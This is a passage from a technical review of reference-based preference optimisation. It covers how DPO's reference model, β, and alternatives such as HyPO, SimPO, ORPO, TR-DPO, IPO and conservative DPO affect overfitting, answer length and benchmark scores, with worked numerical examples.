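Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, treat the fading pull on pairs like the one in the worked example as a defect, which they call "premature satisfaction". DPO trains the policy to beat the reference's gap, but people use the policy without the reference. When the reference favours the rejected answer, the pull weakens as soon as the policy favours that answer less strongly than the reference does, even if the policy still prefers it to the chosen answer.

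Pairs in which the reference favours the rejected answer are common. The researchers measured the gaps of three Llama 3 8B models on the UltraFeedback training set. Even the best model, which had already been through preference training, favoured the rejected answer in about 45% of pairs. The researchers did not adjust for length, so in some of these pairs the model will have favoured the rejected answer only because the chosen one was longer.

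Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, replaces the reference's gap with zero whenever it is negative:

loss = −log σ(β · [policy's gap − max(0, reference's gap)]).

Nothing changes for pairs where the reference gives the chosen answer the higher probability. On the worked pair, the reference's gap becomes 0 instead of −4. With β = 1, the weight in the second row rises from 0.05 to 0.73, and it falls to 0.5 only when the model being trained gives both answers equal probability. With β = 0.1, the weight in that row rises from 0.43 to 0.52.

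Yuan and colleagues isolated this change by training a Llama 3 8B model with DPO and with HyPO from the same fine-tuned starting point, using the same reference and β = 0.01. HyPO raised the share of held-out pairs that the policy ranked correctly by raw probability from 55.9% to 60.4%. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen answers to ordinary DPO raised it only to 56.3%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares answers to everyday requests, the HyPO model beat the DPO model in 55.9% of comparisons.

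The headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on two benchmarks, comes from a version that also uses a reference model that has already had preference training and requires the policy to beat the reference's gap by a fixed extra amount. On the Llama 3 models, this version scored 8.9 percentage points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval. With the clipped gap alone, the lead was 4.7 points, about half as large.

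HyPO also protects less against bad labels than DPO does. DPO starts every pair at a weight of 0.5, whereas HyPO starts pairs at a higher weight if the label contradicts the reference. With β = 1, the worked pair would start at 0.98. If the label is wrong and the reference is right, HyPO pushes the policy harder towards the wrong answer. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO relies on generally reliable labels and may amplify severe label noise.

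### How this differs from RLHF's penalty

RLHF applies its penalty to answers that the policy generates during training, so developers cannot compute the reference's contribution in advance. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticises the amount of computation needed to generate these answers. It replaces the KL penalty with a supervised loss on a fixed set of answers, and this loss needs no reference model.

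DPO compares probabilities only on answers already in the data. For a small margin m, its loss is approximately log 2 − m/2 + m²/8. The middle term lowers the loss as the margin increases, while the squared term raises it as the margin moves away from zero. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of restraint offline regularisation, because it comes from the fixed dataset, and shows that it generally differs from the KL divergence that RLHF penalises, so keeping one small does not guarantee that the other stays small.

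If the reference model wrote the answers in the data, those answers are most like the policy's own early in training, when the policy is still close to the reference. As the policy moves away from the reference, it may start to write answers that the data do not contain.

In the earlier example with three possible answers, the reference gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.4 and C 0.1, and the preference data compare only A and B. Suppose the policy moves to 0.05, 0.04 and 0.91. A is still 1.25 times as likely as B, so the margin is still 0 and the DPO loss is still 0.693, even though the KL divergence has risen from 0 to 1.80. In RLHF, this policy would write C about nine times in ten, and the KL penalty would take 2.2β off its score each time.

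## What happens when the reference is loosened, replaced or removed?

Developers can loosen the reference's constraint on the trained model by lowering β, replace the reference with another model, or remove it from the loss. Liu and colleagues tried all three in 2024 with the same data and benchmark, so the results are directly comparable.

### Lowering β

They started from two fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Tulu 2, and trained each on UltraFeedback for three passes. From each run they kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. GPT-4 judged the models' answers to about 800 AlpacaEval 2 prompts against its own. The score is the percentage of comparisons the trained model wins, corrected for GPT-4's bias toward long answers. Both models were small even for 2024, so the differences between settings matter more than the scores themselves.

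| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate |

Weakening the constraint that keeps the model close to the reference helped up to a point and then hurt. Mistral did best with the constraint strength, β, at 0.01 and Tulu 2 at 0.02, both well below the 0.1 that earlier projects had used for these models. At 0.01, Tulu 2 scored lower than before DPO, and at 0.005 its answers degenerated. A Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters also did best at 0.02 and degenerated at 0.001.

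The exact position of each peak is uncertain. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) reports standard deviations of about 0.8 points for scores on this benchmark, so Mistral's results at 0.02 and 0.01 are indistinguishable. The drop of almost 4 points at 0.005 is too large to be explained by that noise.

No single β suits every model and task. Gorbatovski and colleagues chose 0.05 for dialogue with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, while Rafailov and colleagues had used 0.5 for summarisation. Since better ranking accuracy does not guarantee better answers, developers have to generate answers at several values of β and judge the results.

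To find out why a small β is risky, Liu and colleagues compared each token's log-probability under the trained model and the reference, averaged over held-out data. Most tokens had become slightly less likely, but a few had changed enormously, and more did so when β was smaller. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-answer token, which a model produces when it has finished, had the largest drop. A fall of 10 in log-probability makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. A model that rarely produces the end-of-answer token keeps writing, and answers did become longer as β fell.

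The DPO loss does not prevent such extremes because it depends only on an answer's total log-probability. The implicit reward is the same whether 100 tokens have each become about 10% less likely or a single token has become 22,000 times less likely, since both give a log-ratio of −10. Liu and colleagues consider this a partial explanation of the degeneration, since they did not test whether limiting the change per token would prevent it.

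### Removing the reference

Without the reference, the loss for a pair is

−log σ(β · log π(y_w | x) − β · log π(y_l | x)).

The offset that DPO stores for each pair is now zero. Liu and colleagues prove that this loss corresponds to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. The reason is visible in the KL divergence, which splits into two sums:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log π(y | x) − Σ π(y | x) · log π_ref(y | x).

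The first sum is the policy's entropy with the sign reversed. If the reference gave every answer the same probability, the second sum would be the same for all policies and could not affect training. The objective would then be

maximise E[r(x, y)] + β · H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(y | x) · log π(y | x).

The optimal policy for this objective is π*(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), which contains no reference probability. Solving for the reward and subtracting one answer's reward from the other's cancels Z(x) as before, which gives the loss above. Dropping the reference from DPO is therefore equivalent to using a reference that assigns every answer the same probability.

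For the three answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, removing the reference changes the optimum at β = 1 from 0.215, 0.467 and 0.318 to 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. C's low reference probability no longer lowers its share. That would be an improvement if these were the only possible answers, but most strings of tokens are nonsense. Suppose there are also 1,000 nonsensical answers, each with a reward of −3. Without a reference, they would together receive 82% of the probability. With a reference that gave them a total probability of one in a million, they would together receive about two in a hundred million.

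Liu and colleagues trained Mistral without the reference model. They also tried replacing the reference with the probability that the fine-tuned model assigns to the answer without the prompt. This indicates how plausible the text is in general, but not whether it fits the prompt. They tuned β separately for each method.

| Training | Best β | Score | Raw probability correct | Mean answer length |
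|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 |
| No reference | 100 | 12.84 | 69.7% | 744 |
| Reference without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 |

Removing the reference lowered the score by 3.4 points and doubled the length of the answers. The prompt-blind reference brought the length almost back to DPO's level but recovered little of the lost score. DPO's advantage depended on tuning. With β = 0.1, DPO would have led the reference-free model by only 1.2 points, and with β = 0.005 it would have been slightly behind.

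At β = 100, the entropy bonus would make almost all answers equally likely at the theoretical optimum, and such a model could not write sentences. The reference-free model did not end up near that optimum. During training, a large β makes the pair weight respond more sharply to the difference in log-probability between the two answers. Without a reference, the weight is close to 1 while the policy gives the rejected answer clearly more probability, and it falls below 1% once the chosen answer leads by 0.05 in log-probability. Training thus corrects wrong rankings and then almost stops, which fits the high ranking accuracy in the table.

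The end-of-answer token again accounts for much of the extra length. The reference-free models gave it more extreme probabilities than DPO did but distinguished less between the ends of chosen and rejected answers, so DPO had learned more about where a good answer should stop.

### Using a different model as the reference

If a copy of the starting model limits the policy, a stronger model might be a better reference. Liu and colleagues tried Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which scored 20.55 on the benchmark, and Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scored 34.40, as references. The table gives the best score for each combination, with its β in brackets.

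| Model being trained | Own copy as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.25 (0.01) | 20.25 (1) | 15.37 (0.01) |
| Tulu 2 7B | 10.46 (0.02) | 7.85 (1) | 11.17 (1) |

Mistral gained 4 points from a reference built on the same base model, but nothing from the much stronger Llama 3. Tulu 2, which is based on Llama 2, did best with Llama 3. With the Mistral reference it scored below its starting point, and it degenerated when β was 0.1 or less. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is similar to the model being trained. But Tulu 2's gain of 0.7 points is within the benchmark's noise, so the positive evidence comes mainly from one pairing. It is also unclear what kind of similarity matters. Tulu 2 and Llama 3 split text into different tokens, but DPO can still be used because its loss uses only each model's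 log-probability for the whole answer.

The best β was much larger with a suitable stronger reference. When the policy and the reference start as different models, margins do not start at zero. With a large β, DPO makes large updates on pairs where the policy favours the chosen answer over the rejected one by less than the reference does, and the updates shrink once the policy favours it by the same amount. The policy thus learns some of the stronger model's relative preferences. When the reference is a copy of the starting policy, there are no such preferences to learn, and a large β only keeps the policy close to where it started.

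A reference model already trained on the same preference data adds less. Liu and colleagues trained the original fine-tuned Mistral model again, using their best DPO-trained version as the reference. The result scored 16.75, compared with 16.24 for the reference. Pan and colleagues also replace the usual copy of the starting model with what they call a guiding reference model.

Developers can also combine several references. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes computing the DPO loss once for each reference and taking a weighted average. Each reference contributes its own offset, so a pair's weight in the gradient is also an average. Suppose β is 0.1, the policy's gap is 0, and two equally weighted references have gaps of −4 and 2. The margins are 0.4 and −0.2, the weights are 0.40 and 0.55, and the pair's combined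 weight is about 0.48. As with a single reference, using several changes the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction.

### SimPO and ORPO

Other researchers have designed losses to work without a reference from the start. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the average log-probability per token, so that training rewards something close to what determines the model's output in use. Their loss is

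−log σ((β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l | x) − γ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and γ is a target margin, the lead that the chosen answer should reach.

Averaging the log-probability over an answer's tokens compensates for a side effect of removing the reference. Long answers have low log-probabilities because they contain more tokens. In DPO this effect mostly cancels, because the reference model's log-probability is low for the same reason. Without a reference, a long chosen answer starts with a lower score than a short rejected one, and training has to inflate the probability of long sequences to make up the difference.

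In the earlier worked example, the chosen answer had a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −36. If they contain 50 and 30 tokens, their averages per token are −0.8 and −1.2, so the chosen answer is now ahead. Multiplying the difference by β = 2 gives a lead of 0.8. Subtracting a target margin of γ = 1 leaves −0.2, which gives the pair a weight of 0.55. With γ = 0, the weight would be 0.31.

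Meng and colleagues tested SimPO with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In the "base" runs they fine-tuned the models themselves and used the UltraFeedback answers. In the "instruct" runs they started from the developers' own chat models, sampled new answers from those models, and let a small ranking model choose the best and worst. These are the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores:

| Method | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 instruct |
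|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points without a reference model, so a good result does not require one. Both of its changes, averaging and a target margin, contributed. Without averaging, Mistral's scores fell to 11.9 and 19.1, below DPO's, and its answers became long and repetitive. With averaging but no target margin, the scores were 16.8 and 30.9.

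SimPO's target margin, γ, does not restrain the policy as a reference does, although overviews such as that by Raheja and Pochhi list it as the method's regulariser. A larger γ raises every pair's weight, so training pushes the policy harder. When Meng and colleagues increased γ, held-out ranking accuracy kept improving, but the log-probability of the chosen answers fell and the win rate rose and then dropped. They recommend a γ between 0.5 and 1.5, with β between 2 and 2.5. This β is not comparable with DPO's because it multiplies an average over tokens rather than a sum.

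Meng and colleagues attribute SimPO's stability to a small learning rate, varied preference data and the general robustness of language models. They found that the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small, but they measured it on the chosen answers in held-out data, which might not reveal a shift towards text outside the data. They observed no collapse with proper tuning, but warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's answers degenerate.

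Pan and colleagues describe SimPO as less robust than DPO because it lacks a reference constraint. *Fine-Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Automatic Pronunciation Assessment* (2025) reports that SimPO alone sometimes made the model depart from the prompt's instructions. The researchers added an ordinary imitation loss to correct this.

ORPO has such a loss built in. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. Let p(y) be the exponential of an answer's average log-probability per token, which is a typical probability for one of its tokens. The loss is

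−log p(y_w) − λ · log σ(log[p(y_w)/(1 − p(y_w))] − log[p(y_l)/(1 − p(y_l))]).

The first term is the imitation loss on the chosen answer. The second, weighted by λ, compares the odds of the two answers, where an answer's odds are its probability p divided by 1 − p. For the worked pair, p is 0.45 for the chosen answer and 0.30 for the rejected one, so the odds are 0.82 and 0.43, and the loss is 0.80 + 0.42λ.

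ORPO's first term, which trains the policy to imitate the chosen answers, takes over part of the reference's role. An objective that only compares two answers can improve while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The imitation term counteracts this by penalising any drop in the chosen answer's likelihood. But it ties the policy to those answers rather than to the model it started from, so its value as an anchor depends on how good they are.

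Whether ORPO beats DPO depends on DPO's β. Liu and colleagues cite an ORPO score of 14.7 for a comparable Mistral model, while DPO scores 14.03 at β = 0.1 and 16.25 at β = 0.01. Meng and colleagues tuned every method and found that ORPO scored lower than DPO in all four settings.

### An entropy bonus in online training

SimPO trains on a fixed set of answers. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) asked whether it would also succeed in online training, where the policy learns from its own answers. They showed that the core of SimPO follows from the entropy objective above, and that the averaging and the target margin are practical additions. They then trained Pythia models with reinforcement learning to summarise Reddit posts, using either the usual KL penalty or an entropy bonus averaged over tokens.

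At a learning rate of one millionth, training stayed stable with the KL penalty, but models of all three sizes over-optimised with the entropy bonus. At a tenth of that rate, the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters were stable with the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still over-optimised with every bonus the researchers tried, even when they halved this lower rate, and never improved on its starting point. The 1-billion-parameter model did about as well with no bonus, so the lower learning rate, rather than the entropy bonus, had kept it stable.

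As the policy drifts from the reference, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back. The entropy bonus does not, because it adds more to an answer's score the less likely that answer is under the policy. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so the middle-sized model may have been the least stable by chance, but the contrast between the two kinds of training was large and consistent.

Çağatan and Akgün suggest that in offline training the reference mainly supplies a moderate margin, which a constant like γ can replace. Their evidence is a DPO run on Pythia 1B in which the reference's gap, averaged over each batch, stayed within a narrow range. Averages can hide pairs with very different gaps, such as the dialogue in which the reference favoured the rejected answer by 457.6. A fixed γ treats all pairs alike, and the researchers note that it cannot adapt as the reference does.

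### References that move

Gorbatovski and colleagues keep the reference but update it during training, a method they call TR-DPO, for "trust region". At each step, the gradual version sets the reference's weights to α times the policy's current weights plus (1 − α) times the reference's old weights, so α = 0 gives ordinary DPO. The periodic version copies the policy into the reference every τ steps.

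Their reason is that the DPO loss flattens as margins grow. Its curvature with respect to the margin m is σ(m) · (1 − σ(m)), which is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.045 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. Chosen answers often lose probability during DPO training, and the researchers suspect that this loss of probability is hard to reverse where the curvature is so low. Copying the policy into the reference resets the margin to 0, which restores the curvature. In the worked pair with β = 1, the weight had fallen to 0.05 at a margin of 3, and a copy returns it to 0.5.

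Repeated copying also removes the limit that β sets on the policy's total movement. Suppose training reaches the optimum for a given reference, the policy becomes the new reference, and training reaches the optimum again. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so after k rounds

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β),

where π_ref is the original reference. This is the optimum that ordinary DPO would have with β/k. For the three answers, two rounds with β = 1 give 0.056, 0.332 and 0.612, the same as one round with β = 0.5. With enough rounds, the highest-scoring answer takes all the probability.

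Real training stops well short of each method's optimum, so the path it takes can still affect the result. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied β in DPO and TR-DPO to compare quality at different distances from the starting model. GPT-4 rated Pythia 2.8B's answers to 150 provocative prompts on qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. Close to the starting model, the two methods did about equally well. Further away, DPO's ratings fell sooner and TR-DPO's peaked higher. Lowering β in DPO was not enough to reach the same quality.

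The researchers found similar evidence when they trained a tiny network on a single preference pair, with only nine possible sequences. DPO moved some probability to the seven sequences outside the pair, whereas TR-DPO moved it to the chosen sequence.

Results on larger tasks were less consistent. GPT-4 compared TR-DPO with DPO on 500 prompts per task. TR-DPO used α = 0.6 for gradual updates and τ = 512 for periodic updates. The table gives TR-DPO's win and loss percentages, and the rest were ties.

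| Pythia model | Dialogue, gradual | Dialogue, periodic | Summaries, gradual | Summaries, periodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | 42.4 / 32.4 | 39.8 / 36.8 | 46.4 / 41.8 | 47.4 / 42.0 |
| 6.9B | 35.0 / 40.6 | 39.6 / 37.4 | 40.0 / 47.8 | 49.4 / 41.0 |
| 12B | 40.0 / 36.0 | 39.4 / 34.2 | 43.8 / 45.0 | 42.0 / 45.6 |

TR-DPO won more often than it lost in eight of the twelve comparisons. Some of the periodic runs barely tested the effect of updating the reference model. With about 73,000 summary pairs in batches of 128, training lasts about 570 steps, so τ = 512 allows only one update, about 90% of the way through.

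The evidence from Llama 3 8B is stronger. When the reference was updated every 32 steps, about 14 times in all, the base model scored 27.7 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.2 for DPO. The instruct model gained less, scoring 42.8 compared with 40.3 for DPO. The DPO scores come from Meng and colleagues, whose base model started about 2 points lower, so part of the base model's larger gain may reflect the starting point. But the base model's score also rose steadily in the researchers' own runs as they updated the reference more often, from 20.3 with updates every 256 steps to 27.7 with updates every 32.

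Updating the reference model too fast is harmful. Training became unstable with α = 0.9 or with τ below 16, and the Pythia model repeated words with α = 0.6 and a β of only 0.01. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that Pythia 2.8B, trained with α = 0.8 and tested on writing summaries, won 19.0% of comparisons with DPO and lost 75.4%. The same α had given the best result among gradual updates on the Llama 3 base model, so a rate that works for one model can harm another.

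With a moving reference, developers also can no longer compute the reference's gaps once and remove the model from memory, though the reference updates lengthened DPO training by only 3–4%. More seriously, the loss function stops comparing the policy with the model it started from. If the policy develops a fault between updates, the next reference has it too, and later training no longer counts it as a departure. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), which merges models over repeated rounds of DPO, describes the same danger, that updates may continue in a biased direction once the reference is no longer a reliable anchor.

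## Why can DPO overfit even with the reference in place?

A frozen reference can still fail to restrain the policy. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this happens when every label for a pair favours the same answer. The best-fitting policy then gives the other answer zero probability, however large β is.

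### Unanimous labels

If a share α of people prefer the chosen answer, the optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds between the two answers by [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β). A large β keeps this factor small for almost every α. With β = 10, it is 1.15 when 80% of people agree, 1.58 when 99% agree, and only 4 when one person in a million disagrees. When nobody disagrees, the factor is infinite for every β, because the Bradley–Terry model then requires an infinite reward gap, while the KL penalty for giving the rejected answer zero probability is finite.

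Small samples of preference labels are often unanimous, even though people rarely agree completely. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, so the correct margin is log 4, or 1.39. A single label is always unanimous, and it favours B one time in five. Three labels will all favour A with probability 0.8³ = 0.51, and ten labels will all favour A 11% of the time.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that preference datasets usually have one label per pair, or at most a few. With one label, the DPO loss is −log σ(m), which keeps falling however large the margin m grows. They prove that if no answer appears in more than one pair, and the policy can set each answer's probability separately, every margin is infinite at the optimum. β affects how fast training approaches that optimum but not the optimum itself.

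Conflicting labels can prevent this. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the three margins must sum to zero, and the best fit leaves the policy equal to the reference. A language model also uses the same weights for all pairs, so raising one margin may lower another. Fisch and colleagues still consider their assumption fairly realistic, because a typical dataset is far too small to fully constrain a model with billions of parameters.

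### What a separate reward model changes

RLHF's reward model has the same weakness in principle, since its loss on a pair with one label also keeps falling as the reward gap grows. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice reward models underfit such labels, and that developers often regularise them. The rewards therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty can keep the policy close to the reference. If the reward model learns a gap of 3, the optimal policy with β = 1 multiplies the reference's odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about 20, however long the policy trains.

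DPO has no separate stage at which developers could limit the rewards. The policy defines the implicit reward, so developers can only stop the reward growing by stopping the policy from changing. This plausibly explains why RLHF might overfit less, but Azar and colleagues did not test the explanation by training reward models.

### IPO's finite target

Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It comes from a more general objective:

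maximise E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the policy writes y, a fixed source supplies the comparison answer y′, and Ψ is an increasing function. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, choosing Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) gives the optimum that DPO and RLHF share. This function has no upper limit. It counts a rise in win probability from 99% to 99.9% as a gain of 2.31, more than the 2.20 for a rise from 50% to 90%. IPO uses Ψ(q) = q, which makes these gains 0.009 and 0.4.

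An answer's reward is now w(y), its average probability of beating an answer from the fixed source, which lies between 0 and 1. The formula for the optimal policy still applies, with w in place of r. For two answers it gives

h = log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)) = [w(y₁) − w(y₂)]/β,

where h is DPO's margin divided by β. It can never exceed 1/β, even if one answer always wins.

The win probabilities are unknown, so Azar and colleagues substitute the labels. Each pair counts twice, once in each order, with a target for h of 1/β when the winner comes first and 0 when the loser does. They prove that, averaged over the data distribution, this has the same optimum as using the true win probabilities. Adding the two squared errors gives, apart from constants,

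loss = (h − 1/(2β))².

With β = 1, the target for h is 0.5; with β = 0.1, it is 5; and with β = 0.01, it is 50. In the earlier example, the reference's gap was −4, so IPO with β = 0.1 moves the policy's gap to −4 + 5 = 1, which makes the chosen answer 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. If the gap grows past 1, the loss rises and training pushes the gap back down. DPO would keep widening the gap, though more and more slowly.

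A finite target limits the damage from a wrong label but doesn't correct the label. If a pair has only one label and it is wrong, IPO with β = 0.1 still multiplies the odds in favour of the worse answer by e⁵, or about 148. If the pair had many labels and 80% of them were correct, the best value of h would be 3 in favour of the better answer.

IPO also sets the same target for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises this because it strengthens the push on pairs where the preference is slight and weakens it where the preference is clear. Fisch and colleagues found that an extra label can also shrink the gap between two answers even when it agrees with their ranking. Suppose the labels are that A beats B and B beats C. With β = 0.1 and a reference that favours none of the answers, IPO gives each pair a gap of 5, so A leads C by 10. Adding a label that A beats C cuts this lead to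 6.7, because the new pair has its own target of 5.

### Experiments on toy problems

Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on bandit problems, in which there are no prompts and the policy is a list of probabilities for a few answers. In one problem, the data consisted of three preference labels: A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had given A practically all the probability at every β they tried. IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference when β was larger. Its loss is lowest when A has 45% of the probability with β = 1, and 96% with β = 0.1.

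In a larger problem, all 1,000 answers were equally good, so the uniform reference was already the best policy. The data were 1,000 randomly chosen comparisons, so each answer appeared in about two on average. By chance, about 23% of answers would lose every comparison they appeared in, and another 23% would win every one. DPO shifted probability to the apparent winners and left the apparent losers with almost none, and raising β did little to prevent this. IPO also failed at small β but came close to the uniform policy at larger values. In a version with 100 answers, both methods approached the uniform policy as the number of comparisons grew, but IPO needed far fewer.

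These results confirm the mathematics, but the problems in which the answers are equally good favour whichever method restrains the policy more. The policies also had a separate parameter for each answer, so, unlike a language model, they could not generalise from one comparison to similar answers.

### Stopping before the minimum

Margins become infinite only at the minimum of the loss, and language model training stops long before that. If a margin grows at a rate proportional to the pair's weight, it takes about 145 times as long to reach 10 as to reach 5. AdamW offsets part of this slowdown, but margins are still finite after a few passes through the data.

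Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse training that stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value. Their simplified setting has two kinds of prompt, each with a different preferred one-token answer, and a share ε of the labels are flipped at random. If the model's internal representations of the two kinds are well separated, it ranks nearly all new pairs correctly as long as ε is below one half by a margin proportional to √(log N / N), where N is the number of examples. That margin shrinks sevenfold as N grows from 100 to 10,000. Less separated representations require many more examples. Tests with Llama 3.1 8B on statements about personality and beliefs fitted this pattern.

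This tolerance matters because real labels are often wrong. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue comparisons are noisy. But their guarantee covers only how well the implicit reward ranks new pairs, not the quality of the model's answers.

The guarantee covers both IPO and DPO. DPO's loss is also roughly quadratic while margins are small. Tang and colleagues note that real preferences are almost never certain, and found DPO reasonably well behaved in practice. When they tuned β for each loss on a summarisation task, DPO and IPO performed about equally well. In *POPri* (2025), a project that trains language models to write synthetic substitutes for private text, DPO overfitted, but switching to IPO did not stop the overfitting and gave worse results.

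If stopping early is what prevents runaway margins, developers need to know when to stop, and the usual signals are unreliable. *Zephyr* (2023) reports that the chat model Zephyr 7B ranked its training pairs perfectly after one pass of DPO, a sign of strong overfitting. Yet the version that did best on two chat benchmarks had gone through three passes. The extra passes helped only when supervised fine-tuning had lasted a single pass. After longer fine-tuning, further DPO training made the model worse.

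The standard alternative is to use held-out loss to decide when to stop training, but *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) calls it only a loose proxy for what matters. A single stopping point may also not suit every pair. Fisch and colleagues studied a simple model that ignores word order and found that a chosen answer loses probability faster when it closely resembles the rejected one. Stopping early enough to protect such pairs leaves others undertrained.

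### Label smoothing

Developers can also give the DPO loss a finite minimum by assuming that some labels are wrong. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) credits this method, conservative DPO, to Mitchell (2023). If each label is wrong with probability ε, the loss is

−(1 − ε) · log σ(m) − ε · log σ(−m).

The second term is the loss for the opposite label, and it grows with the margin. For a pair with one label, the minimum is at m = log[(1 − ε)/ε], which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 4.6 for ε = 0.01. β again controls how far the policy's gap moves from the reference's at the optimum. With ε = 0.1, it moves by 2.2 when β = 1 and by 22 when β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, IPO's target of 5 is much stricter.

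Like IPO, conservative DPO treats doubtful and obvious labels alike. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes estimating each pair's chance of being mislabelled. If the estimated chance is one half, the pair has no effect on training. Above one half, training can favour the answer that the labeller rejected. This could correct mistakes as well as limit their effect, but only if the estimates are good. If a dataset records the share of judges who favoured an answer, developers can use that share in place of 1 − ε, as *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) discusses.

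### Matching an explicit reward model

Fisch and colleagues bring the reward model back but keep DPO's simple training procedure. They first fit an ordinary reward model r to the preference pairs, then train the policy's implicit rewards to match its scores:

loss = [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β · h]².

So each pair has a finite target that reflects how much better one answer seems. Developers can compute the scores once before training, and the policy does not have to generate any answers.

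A single reward model may be wrong, so the researchers also tried an ensemble of five. At each step, the policy learns from whichever reward model best matches its implicit rewards. An extra penalty discourages the policy from giving low probability to answers to which the reference assigns high probability.

They tested these methods on Reddit summaries. To have a known standard of quality, they trained one reward model as an "oracle" and relabelled all the pairs with it. They selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs, with the longer summary winning between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the set. The oracle tended to score longer summaries higher, so the sets in which shorter ones usually won were the most misleading. Whenever the longer summary won half the pairs or fewer, every version that matched reward model scores beat both DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best.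 When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, a single reward model did best.

The length bias in this experiment is a systematic flaw in the training data, so the results are only indirect evidence about overfitting to chance patterns. A finite target also does not seem to explain the whole gain from matching the reward model's scores. IPO has a finite target and still did worse. A variant that added the extra penalty to the DPO loss also has one, but it did no better than matching the scores. The scores themselves apparently helped, which fits the earlier finding that ordinary reward models often rank new answers better than implicit ones.

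Without an artificial bias, the benefit was small. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the DPO model beat the fine-tuned starting model in 64.2% of comparisons, the version with a single reward model did so in 65.6%, and the ensemble version in 65.8%. In direct comparisons with DPO, the ensemble version won 49.7% of the time and lost 46.9%, while the version with a single reward model won and lost equally often.

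### Skills outside the preference data

Preference training can also damage abilities that the preference pairs do not cover. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* calls this overfitting, though it is closer to forgetting, since it can happen without the model learning any accidental pattern in the labels. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B either on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations of everyday situations, or on mathematics problems. They then trained each model for one pass on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons. Their reference-free method, MPO, includes a supervised loss on earlier training data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

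| Test | Before preference training | DPO | IPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84.1 | 80.1 | 81.7 | 86.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 64.8 | 58.9 | 58.5 | 67.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 17.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 16.0 |

Mathematics performance fell about as much with IPO as with DPO, so unlimited margins are unlikely to be the main cause. Both losses cover only answers in the preference data, so neither directly penalises a change in how the policy solves equations. MPO's better results come partly from continued training on the earlier data, which the researchers acknowledge could lead to overfitting on those data instead.

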